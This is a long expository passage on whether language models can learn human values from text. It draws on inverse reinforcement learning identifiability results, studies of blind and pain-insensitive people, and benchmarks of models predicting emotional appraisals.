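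A commenter who had read the dispute concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett's side meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. For example, many slave owners three centuries ago would have defended slavery if asked, but one can hope that most would have changed their minds after enough honest thought. The commenter thought that GPT-4 could already give the first kind of answer, but that the second would require new moral ideas and arguments, which he considered about as hard to produce as new science. Barnett replied that an AI with a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, needs much less than ideal reflection.

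*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes an evolutionary definition of human values to replace definitions based on ideal reflection. The choice of definition affects how much the missing reward function matters. If values are what people answer when asked, text contains many examples, and nobody needs to know which circuits produced them. If values are what people would endorse on reflection, a model has to predict how they would change their minds, which probably depends in part on what they innately find painful or moving. If values are defined in evolutionary terms, most of what a model would need to learn is innate.

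### Whether a model has room for the innate part

Another commenter on Barnett's argument reasoned that human values must be much less complicated than the human genome, since Yudkowsky had traced them back to evolution and the genome. He estimated that GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger than the genome, so he found it unsurprising that the model represented human values.

The arithmetic is simple. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

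$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,045 times as much as the human genome.

But a weight can't hold 16 bits of useful knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on this and an earlier estimate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a similar experiment with small models. If these figures hold for much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 50 to 235 genomes'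 worth of information. Even at the lowest estimate, a model with 8 billion weights could store one genome.

So the innate part of human values is small enough to fit. Most of the genome's 775 megabytes can't be about motivation, since the same sequence also has to specify the rest of the body. But the commenter's inference works only for the innate part. The genome specifies a brain that learns, and describing what a person learns in forty years, including words like "thief" that aren't in the genome, can take far more information than describing how to build that brain.

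Having room for something also doesn't mean that a model contains it. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity using models that were full of random data and contained nothing about people. Pretraining fills a model with whatever helps it predict text, which may or may not include the brain's rules for assigning reward. A model that had memorized the whole human genome, which is public, would still have to work out how a cell turns that sequence into a brain and what the resulting circuits reward.

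In principle, a learner could identify one human genome among all possible sequences of the same length with 6.2 billion yes-or-no questions, because each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining candidates. The web collection C4 has 156 billion tokens, about 25 times the number of questions. But many of those tokens come from patents, and nobody chose the text to answer questions about the reward function.

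## Whether recorded behavior determines the drives behind it

A model with room for the innate part of human values may still be unable to infer it, because different drives can lead people to do and write the same things. Suppose a woman usually gives half of her sandwich to a colleague who has forgotten his lunch, and her other colleagues always see her do it. She may be kind, or she may want the others to think well of her. A record of a thousand such lunches would fit both explanations equally well.

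### Many rewards for one behavior

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), asked which reward functions could explain an agent that always acts optimally. Suppose the agent follows a policy π, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows π from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would do better in any situation:

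$$Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Every reward function that satisfies these inequalities explains the behavior. A reward of zero for everything always satisfies them, since both sides are then zero. For a woman who cared about nothing, giving away her sandwich would be as good as anything else she could do. Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the many functions that fit, one that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but we can't tell from the behavior alone whether it picks the right function.

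Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does. We can also rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere by assuming that people care about something. But kindness and the wish for approval are different motives, because they would lead the woman to act differently in other situations.

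People also don't always choose what they value most. Many researchers therefore assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta R(b))}$$

Here *R*(*a*) is the reward of option *a*, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a mistake. With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the gap between the rewards. If β is 2 and the reward for giving is 1 higher than the reward for keeping, she gives with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or 88 percent. If β is 1 and the gap is 2, the probability is the same. Her lunches would therefore look the same if she wanted to give twice as strongly but chose half as consistently.

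If β is the same for all her choices, this is only a difference in units, like dollars and cents. It becomes a problem if she thinks hard about money but decides about food on impulse, because a learner that assumed one β for both would misjudge how much money she would give up to feed someone.

Choices with later consequences are ambiguous even to someone who knows β. The woman may enjoy giving, or she may expect her colleague to return the favor next week. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. Pick any numbers you like for *v*(*s*), the overall value of being in situation *s*. There is then a reward function *f* that fits both those numbers and the observed behavior:

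$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

In this formula π(*a* | *s*) is the observed probability of choosing *a* in situation *s*, γ is the weight of the future relative to the present, and *s*′ is the next situation. With ten situations and two options in each, a reward function consists of twenty numbers. The behavior provides only ten independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each situation add up to 1. We can therefore infer from the record how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that attraction comes from its consequences.

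### The same behavior from opposite wants

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward function into behavior a *planner*, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. A person with planner *p* and reward function *R* behaves according to *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Two minus signs cancel:

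$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

If *p* is perfectly rational, −*p* is perfectly anti-rational and always picks whatever is worst by the agent's own standards. So the woman at lunch could want her colleague to eat and act sensibly on that wish, or she could hate to see him eat and always do what she hates. Observing her in new situations wouldn't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation.

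Preferring simpler explanations gives a learner little reason to reject the anti-rational story, although most people would call the story absurd and expect that preference to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the anti-rational story is the program for the sensible one with little more than two minus signs added, so it is hardly longer.

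Other bad explanations may be even shorter than the right one. One is that the woman wants nothing and has a planner that happens to produce her behavior. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, which makes her perfectly rational. The right explanation would have to describe her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

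The argument about minus signs is a short proof, but it needs a programming language in which flipping a sign takes little code. One could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right explanation is longer than the bad ones, and they support this with informal arguments. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They add that humans must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

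### Which lunches would tell

If we assume that the woman more or less does what she wants, we can test whether she is kind. Let *k* be the value to her of a hungry colleague getting food, *a* the value to her of the others seeing her generosity, and *c* the value to her of the half sandwich she would give up. We set β to 1. When the others are watching, giving is worth *k* + *a* − *c* more to her than keeping.

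Suppose that *c* is 1. A purely kind woman might have *k* = 3 and *a* = 0, and a woman who wants only approval might have *k* = 0 and *a* = 3. The noisy-choice formula then gives these probabilities of sharing:

| Situation | Advantage of giving | Only kind | Only wants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is hungry and the others are watching | *k* + *a* − *c* | 88% | 88% |
| He is hungry and nobody can find out who gave the food | *k* − *c* | 88% | 27% |
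| He has just eaten, but the others would still admire the offer | *a* − *c* | 27% | 88% |

The ordinary lunches in the top row can't distinguish the two women, but either of the other situations can. In the middle row, the hungry man must not know who gave him the food, so the woman would have to leave it in the office fridge with his name on it and no note. If the other colleagues only left the room, he would still know whom to thank.

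Most people probably have both motives, and we can use the same three situations to measure the mixture. Suppose she shares 88 percent of the time in the top row and 62 percent in each of the others. Solving the formula for the advantage of giving, we get 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The difference between the top and middle rows gives *a* = 1.5. The bottom row then gives *c* = 1, and the middle row gives *k* = 1.5. Since *a* and *k* are equal, she cares as much about feeding him as about being admired for it.

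These numbers describe what she values now, which may differ from her innate drives. Perhaps her parents praised her for sharing until feeding people became pleasant in itself. She would then leave food in the fridge anonymously, and the test would correctly identify her as kind, even though the drive that produced her kindness was a wish for approval. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* it prevents the flu. The method recovers the total value of an outcome to a person, which is different from reward in the psychological sense. To find the innate drive behind the woman's kindness, a learner would need to know how she came to be kind.

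### What varied circumstances add

The table works because it changes the circumstances, and there are theorems about how far this can go. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x and often passes through square y on the way. We can't tell whether it values y or just happens to walk through it. But if the experimenter moves the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y is only four, and the agent goes to y, it must value y. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

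An experimenter who could design any environment would need few of them to infer how much an agent values each state. She would first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. Then she would have it choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best or worst state, adjusting the odds until it was indifferent. Because each choice halves the range of possible odds, and she can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

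Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ enough in what actions lead to or the agents differ enough in how much they care about the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and also shows that some ambiguity about the reward function remains no matter how much behavior is observed.

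This is encouraging for learning from text, because text describes people in a much wider range of circumstances than any experimenter could arrange. It describes them sharing food at banquets, during sieges, with their children and with prisoners of war. But the proof by Cao and colleagues requires the agents in both environments to have the same reward function. People at a banquet and people in a besieged city may have the same innate drives but different learned values. If people share less during a siege, they may be hungrier, or the siege may have changed what they care about. Letters one person wrote before and after the siege would be better evidence, though her values may have changed too.

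Text also doesn't cover all circumstances equally. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses people's behavior on the discussion site Reddit to infer what they find rewarding. Someone who posts a kind reply may want to comfort a stranger or may want other users' approval. All the recorded behavior is public, so the data contain nothing like the anonymous sandwich. Much other writing has the same gap, since people mostly write for readers. Diaries and confessions fill some of it by describing what people did when nobody was watching.

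### What people write about their motives

Unlike a record of lunches, text also contains people's own explanations. The woman may write to a friend that she gave away half her sandwich because her colleague looked hungry. But writing this is another action, and a woman who wants approval has good reason to do it. How closely such statements match what people do is a separate empirical question. Even a statement with a known bias can help a learner, just as a scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show who is heavier.

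Other people's explanations may matter more. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that inferring people's desires from their actions can be seen as inverse reinforcement learning. Novels, court records and advice columns are full of such inferences, such as that a man stayed silent out of pride, or that he meant to quit smoking but was too weak. Hardly anyone writes that he smoked because he wanted lung cancer. To predict these passages, a model has to learn which explanations people find reasonable, and these are the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

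That doesn't refute their theorem, because the anti-rational woman would write the same letters as the sensible one. Somebody still has to decide to take human explanations at face value, but this seems a small assumption. Assuming that people mostly pursue what they want and mostly mean what they say is enough to rule out the anti-rational woman and the one who wants nothing.

Getting the details right is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and in which the order of survey questions changed people's accounts of their own values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual models of human choice are wrong in known ways. Most assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk and that their patience is consistent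 over time. Earlier experiments they discuss found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to produce an error-free model of human choice, so they study how much error the inference can tolerate.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers can't check an inferred human reward function against the true one, but they can train a language model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's output. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) did this with two small models rewarded for avoiding toxic language. The recovered reward functions predicted human preferences with up to 85 percent accuracy.

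However, the researchers gave the method non-toxic text from the trained model and toxic text from the untrained one, so the data was already sorted by the distinction the method was supposed to find. In a simpler demonstration, where each sentence described someone with one adjective, the method separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives fairly well. But its ranking of the sentences agreed only loosely with the true ranking, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 means the same order. It had learned whether a sentence was toxic better than how good or bad the sentence was. If the same happened when copying values, the method would learn the norm but miss much of the trade-off.

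Later work tries to measure or reduce the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions that could explain a language model's behavior, rather than a single best guess. A wide distribution means that many different functions fit. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses the cases that an inferred reward function gets wrong to constrain the next attempt, and claims to prove that this narrows the possibilities.

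*Beyond Imitation* (2025) finds a reward function in next-token prediction. Under standard assumptions, the log-probability that an instruction-tuned model gives to each token equals a reward for that token plus a difference between the values of two situations, much as in the formula by Cao and colleagues. Over a whole passage, these differences cancel except at the beginning and end. Pretraining uses the same loss as instruction tuning, so one could also interpret a base model as having learned what human writers find rewarding to write next. But this would be a reward function for writing, and it would give "ashamed" a high reward wherever writers tend to use the word, even though feeling ashamed is unpleasant. Inferring the reward function for living would take another step, with all the ambiguities in the example of the woman's lunches.

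### When the wrong explanation does harm

For many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to make recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers may avoid a hill because they dislike climbing or because they want to save fuel, but the same route suits them either way as long as roads and fuel prices stay about the same.

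The explanation matters when circumstances change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales can't show what a lower one would do. Economists instead inferred Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would leave most people better off and reduce emissions. If they had misread those preferences, they could have matched past sales perfectly and still made a bad forecast. A model that misread the woman's motives would go wrong in the same way once she could give anonymously, which is one reason copying values is harder than predicting familiar behavior.

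The anti-rational explanation is different because it never makes a wrong prediction, however much circumstances change. It does harm only when someone separates the reward function from the planner. A language model that imitates the woman reproduces her behavior as a whole, so it shares her sandwich whichever explanation is true. But suppose developers extract a reward function from her behavior and give it to an AI that plans much better than she does. The AI will make sure her colleague gets lunch if they extract *R*, but will keep him hungry if they extract −*R*.

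## What can be known about a feeling without having it

A language model has never been hungry, so it is at a disadvantage to the woman's colleagues in working out why she gave away half her sandwich. People who have never had a particular sense or feeling are in a partly similar position. They have heard others talk about it all their lives, so researchers can estimate how much talk conveys by comparing what these people know about it with what others know.

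John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would let a blind person understand color. Such a person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" and still suppose that the word described how the flowers feel.

### What people born blind know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' results was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.35 for color. When sorting by color, sighted people put flamingos with pigs, and polar bears with swans and sheep, but the blind participants'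 piles showed no such groups.

Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, even though sighted people found color easiest to describe. When sighted people labeled their color piles, they mostly used the same one or two words, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about color.

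The blind participants' mistakes suggest how they reached their answers. When asked whether animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, 90 percent said that pigeons have feathers, but 30 percent said that elephants have fur and 50 percent said that hippos do. They seem to have reasoned that hippos are land mammals and that land mammals have fur. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while only 20 percent of sighted people did. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

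Two published letters disputed this explanation. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, speakers most often mentioned a color other than the animal's usual one. They talked about white elephants more than gray ones, presumably because everyone knows that elephants are gray. So blind people may have relied on descriptions after all and been misled by them. Ostarek and colleagues also pointed out that someone has to learn that an ostrich is a bird before inferring that it has feathers, and probably learns it from talk.

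Kim and her co-authors replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that blind participants still named an animal's usual color more often than an unusual one. So the participants weren't just counting which words go together, and could tell that the name "Red Lion Hotel" isn't evidence about lions.

In the other letter, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used simple software that learns only which words tend to occur near which others. It partly reproduced the judgments of both groups and recovered much of the animals' family tree, though it captured color much less well than shape. Kim and her co-authors replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that the software made mistakes no person makes, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

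Both sides agree that language is an important source of what blind people know about appearance, but they disagree about how much blind people memorize and how much they work out. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, for example, which they can only have heard from someone. They can infer much more. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colors various manufactured objects have. Both groups guessed that a fairy tale book has more colors than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colors grab a child's attention. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, while a sighted participant's correlated at 0.72.

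Blind people tend to miss details that they can't infer from other things they know and that others have little reason to mention. In earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants labeled bananas yellow and polar bears white. Blind participants in the animal study agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

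Some information about human values is probably both impossible to infer from other facts and rarely written down. For example, a learner can infer that an animal that needs food will enjoy eating, but not how many hours of hunger people would accept to avoid an hour of cold, and hardly anyone writes this down. Writers also favor unusual choices, so novels are more often about a man who gives up a fortune for love than one who keeps his fortune. A model that assumed people make such choices as often as stories describe them would misjudge the trade-offs most people make.

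### How people who feel no pain judge the pain of others

Pain is a closer test for values than an elephant's color, which few people care about. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018), people with this extremely rare condition have never felt pain from any injury, including burns and inflammation.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) tested how patients born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others. When painful situations were described in words, the patients knew as much about how others would feel as people with normal pain perception did. They were also about as likely to infer pain from a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt, without seeing or hearing the victims react, they rated the pain significantly lower, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips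 less unpleasant.

A likely explanation is that people had told the patients all their lives which injuries hurt and how badly. A verbal description names the injury, so the patients could recall what they had been told about it. A silent clip shows a particular blow at a particular angle, and the viewer has to estimate from that how much it hurt. Someone who has had similar accidents can base the estimate on their own wince.

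The patients' ratings of the clips also depended strongly on their emotional empathy, with more empathic patients giving higher ratings. People who felt pain normally showed no such relationship. In a 2009 follow-up, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned participants' brains while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on doctors' empathy, reports that the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex responded in both groups, even though the patients had never felt pain. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the participants who could feel pain seemed to simulate it in a more bodily way. The more empathic patients showed more activity in regions used to take another person's perspective, which may have compensated for the bodily simulation they lacked.

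Like these patients, everyone is unable to feel some kinds of pain. The pain researcher Marco Loggia, commenting on the follow-up in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail.

### Which kind of knowledge predicts what people value

The patients knew a lot about pain, including what causes it, how bad it gets and what people do to stop it, but they didn't know what it feels like. Locke likewise thought no explanation could teach a blind person what color is like.

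The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that there could be *pure thinkers*, beings that think but have never had senses. He disagrees with the view that a being with no sensations couldn't know even a feeling's causes and effects, and could only get from the word "pain" to other words, like the reader of Harnad's dictionary. He compares pure thinkers with the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's character Zoe, who has no sensory experience now but did in the past and can still process sensory information. Kriegel uses Zoe to argue that thinking has a conscious character of its own, apart from any sensation. Chalmers is sympathetic, but his own claim doesn't depend on this. Even if all conscious experience is sensory, pure thinkers are possible as long as a being with no conscious experience can think.

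It is fairly easy to accept that a being without senses could think about prime numbers, but harder to explain how its thoughts could have any content when no perception connects them to the world. On Chalmers's account, the content comes from the inferences the thinker makes, and it is full content, meaning that the thoughts can be true or false. Other philosophers give language models a weaker kind, in which words get meaning from their roles in thought but needn't refer to anything. If Chalmers is right, a being that links "burn" to hot stoves, screaming, cold water and later caution could have the true thought that burns hurt more than bruises, without ever having had either.

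This argument removes one reason for thinking that a model without senses couldn't know anything about human feelings. It is only about what is possible, and doesn't show that any existing language model is a pure thinker or that the right inferences can be learned from text.

A model can predict what people value from the causes and effects of their feelings alone. Suppose that sugar tastes to one man the way salt tastes to another, but both call sugar sweet, put it in their coffee and pay the same for cake. Someone could predict their shopping just as well without knowing about the difference. A difference between two feelings matters to prediction only if it changes what people say or do, which makes it a difference in effects.

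The reward function also describes causes and effects, because it specifies how much reward each state produces. So never having felt anything doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning the reward function. The obstacles, as argued earlier, are that writers can't observe their own circuits and that different drives can produce the same behavior.

However, having a feeling does help people learn its causes and effects. The patients underestimated how much the injuries in the silent clips would hurt someone, apparently because they don't feel pain themselves. People can use their own reactions to judge situations nobody has described to them. A learner without those reactions needs either a description of a similar case or a theory good enough to work out the answer. It would make mistakes about trade-offs in particular. If it underestimated how much a dental procedure hurts, it would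 also underestimate what patients would pay for an anesthetic.

Reproducing someone's values is slightly different from predicting them. A nurse who wants to spare her patients pain cares about pain because of how it feels. A machine that has never felt pain could still identify her patients' pain by its causes and effects and act to prevent it. It would have more trouble with Loggia's dog, or with an animal whose behavior is less like ours. In those cases the nurse has to guess from her own experience of pain, which the machine lacks.

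### One missing feeling and no feelings at all

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* uses language models to estimate how people perceive colors, sounds and other stimuli, and compares the results with what blind people know. It treats both as evidence that language contains rich information about perception. The comparison is useful for perception but much weaker for drives.

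People who can't feel pain still have other human feelings. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition. They could feel touch, itch and tickle, and they had the full normal range of emotions, including painful ones. A person like this who hears that a broken leg is awful can compare it with grief or fear. She already knows what it is to want something to stop, and has to learn only that injuries make other people want that. Similarly, blind people know shape from touch, and Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, though not its color. A base model has no hunger, fear or wish to be liked to start from, so it can't have learned about one drive by comparing it with another that it feels.

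The correlation between empathy and the patients' ratings may make this worse, but it fits two explanations. The more empathic patients may have judged silent injuries better because they felt distress at the sight of them. In that case, other feelings substituted for the missing one, and a model has none to use. Or these patients may have paid more attention to other people's suffering over the years and so learned more about it, which a model could also do by reading.

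Models also have a large advantage over blind people because they have read far more than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4, when trained on text, correctly gives "pink" as the color of the axolotl, a kind of salamander, although blind people tend to miss colors like this. So a model may also pick up information about human values that people rarely mention, as long as someone has mentioned it in writing.

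The same researchers asked a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text their questions about colors. Its answers correlated with people's at about 0.5, and like people it gave more colors to objects that benefit from them. But its estimate for scrapbooking tape was much higher than the human answers would suggest. Models may therefore make different mistakes from blind people, so we can't use studies of blind people to predict where models will go wrong.

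GPT-4 also explained its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen". It had never seen one and was writing what a sighted person would write. A model can likewise describe a toothache as someone who had one would, so its fluency in the first person is no evidence that it has the feeling. To find out what it knows about toothache, researchers have to ask it questions that the feeling would help a person answer correctly, such as which of two unfamiliar injuries people would pay more to avoid.

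## How well models predict emotional reactions and appraisals

Researchers have tested language models on many questions about feelings, and most of these tests draw on *appraisal theory* from psychology. According to this theory, a person evaluates what an event means for her needs and goals, and her emotion follows from that evaluation, or *appraisal*, rather than directly from the event.

### From an event to an emotion

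Suppose two contestants on a game show must each choose to split a prize or steal it. If only one of them steals, that person gets everything. Nadia and her opponent agree to split, and she keeps her word, but he steals.

She wanted the money and didn't get it, so she will probably feel something unpleasant. If she also thinks that her opponent is responsible and treated her unfairly, the theory predicts anger. But if she thinks that he was obviously lying and that she was a fool to trust him, she holds herself responsible for the same event, and regret is more likely.

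*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) lists the effects of an appraisal. Nadia may feel an urge to confront the man, her heart may beat faster, her expression may change, and she consciously feels angry.

Text probably helps with some of these steps more than others. Whether the theft was unfair depends on norms, which people write down. People often write that they were furious because someone broke a promise, so models should easily learn which emotion word goes with an appraisal. How bad losing the money feels and how much the shock exhausts her depend more on her drives and body.

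Early results fit this expectation fairly well. In 2023, Tak and Gratch found that GPT models agreed well with people about appraisals but had trouble predicting how intense an emotion would be and how people would cope with it, according to Ruder and colleagues. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that two 2024 studies, one by Tak and Gratch and one by Gandhi and co-authors, found that models predict appraisals nearly as well as human annotators do. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* gave GPT-3.5 questions from a test of emotional understanding. The model did much better than chance, but its score depended on the prompt, for example on whether it had to appraise the situation before answering.

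### Matching the typical answer

Psychologists have long asked people to rate how happy, sad or exciting they find words such as "respectful". In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to five models, running each model twenty times as if it were twenty participants. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of basic emotions such as happiness and fear correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant a word feels) and 0.79 for arousal (how exciting it feels). Arousal also had the weakest agreement overall when the researchers included other models and ratings of images.

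On every scale, the twenty runs of a model also agreed with one another more than twenty people would. A correlation between averages doesn't show this difference because it compares only the typical answers.

Models do even better on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use with people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. According to the theory, the answer is relief, because something unpleasant has ended. Other questions are about how to handle feelings, such as how to respond to a colleague who starts crying because he has lost his job. The models averaged 81 percent, compared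 with 56 percent for people in the original validation studies.

The models may have seen the answers in training. The full question lists for three of the tests are public, while the other two tests belong to a battery whose questions are at least partly protected by copyright. If the models had memorized the answers, they would probably score higher on the public tests, but they averaged about 80 percent on both groups. This is a rough check, because the tests differ in difficulty and copyright doesn't keep a text out of training data.

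Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests. Human raters found 88 percent of the new scenarios not very similar to any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as difficult as the old ones, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. A model that had only memorized questions would be very unlikely to write tests like these.

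A bigger limitation is that the correct answers come from experts or theories of conflict management in some tests, and from appraisal theory in the test with Alfonso. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists think people typically feel or ought to do. This is useful information about values, but it might differ from what Alfonso would feel.

### Checking the answers with the people concerned

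In 2023, Troiano and colleagues published a collection of people's written descriptions of events they had lived through. Each writer rated their event from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was and how much of it was their own doing. For 1,200 of the events, five readers per event then guessed the writer's ratings. Ruder and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task, with the words that named the writer's emotion hidden.

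GPT-4 predicted the writers' ratings slightly more accurately than the readers did. It was typically off by 1.11 points on how pleasant the event was, while readers were off by 1.23. On whether the writer could easily live with the consequences, GPT-4 was off by 1.65 points and readers by 1.84. These errors are large for a five-point scale, but GPT-4 had the same information as the readers.

This comparison favors a judge who always gives the typical answer. Suppose half the people who lose a prize as Nadia did rate the experience 3 for unpleasantness and half rate it 5, and that nothing in their descriptions shows which. Someone who always guesses 4 is off by 1 every time. Someone who guesses 3 or 5 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Ruder and colleagues measured error by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives:

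$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^2}=\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$$

Always guessing 4 gives the lowest error, 1, although nobody in the example feels a 4. Human readers are probably more like the second judge, since each draws on different life experience to imagine the event.

The results support this explanation. When Ruder and colleagues took the most common answer from the five readers and from five GPT-4 responses, both improved, but the readers now did better on most appraisals. For the writer's own responsibility, the readers' error was 0.83 and GPT-4's was 1.03. Five people make different mistakes, which partly cancel, while GPT-4's five answers about an event are much alike and tend to share the same mistakes.

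In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and longer stories. They collected 1,000 stories about recent emotional events from people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The writers also explained in writing how they had seen the situation and rated it on 22 appraisals. Five observers each read 500 of the stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 again came closer to the writers' appraisals than the observers did, with normalized errors of 0.36 and 0.37, compared with 0.39 for the observers. The two models were also better than the observers at estimating how strong the writers' emotions had been, a weakness of the models Tak and Gratch tested.

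But no model matched the observers at naming the pleasant emotions in a story. Models tended to miss that someone had felt hopeful, grateful or inspired. They were also better at judging whether the event mattered to the writer than at judging who was accountable, how much control the writer had, or how certain the situation was. When Sun and colleagues added the writer's own explanation to the story, every model's appraisals improved. When models wrote the explanations instead, most models' appraisals became less accurate, perhaps because those explanations exaggerated the emotions.

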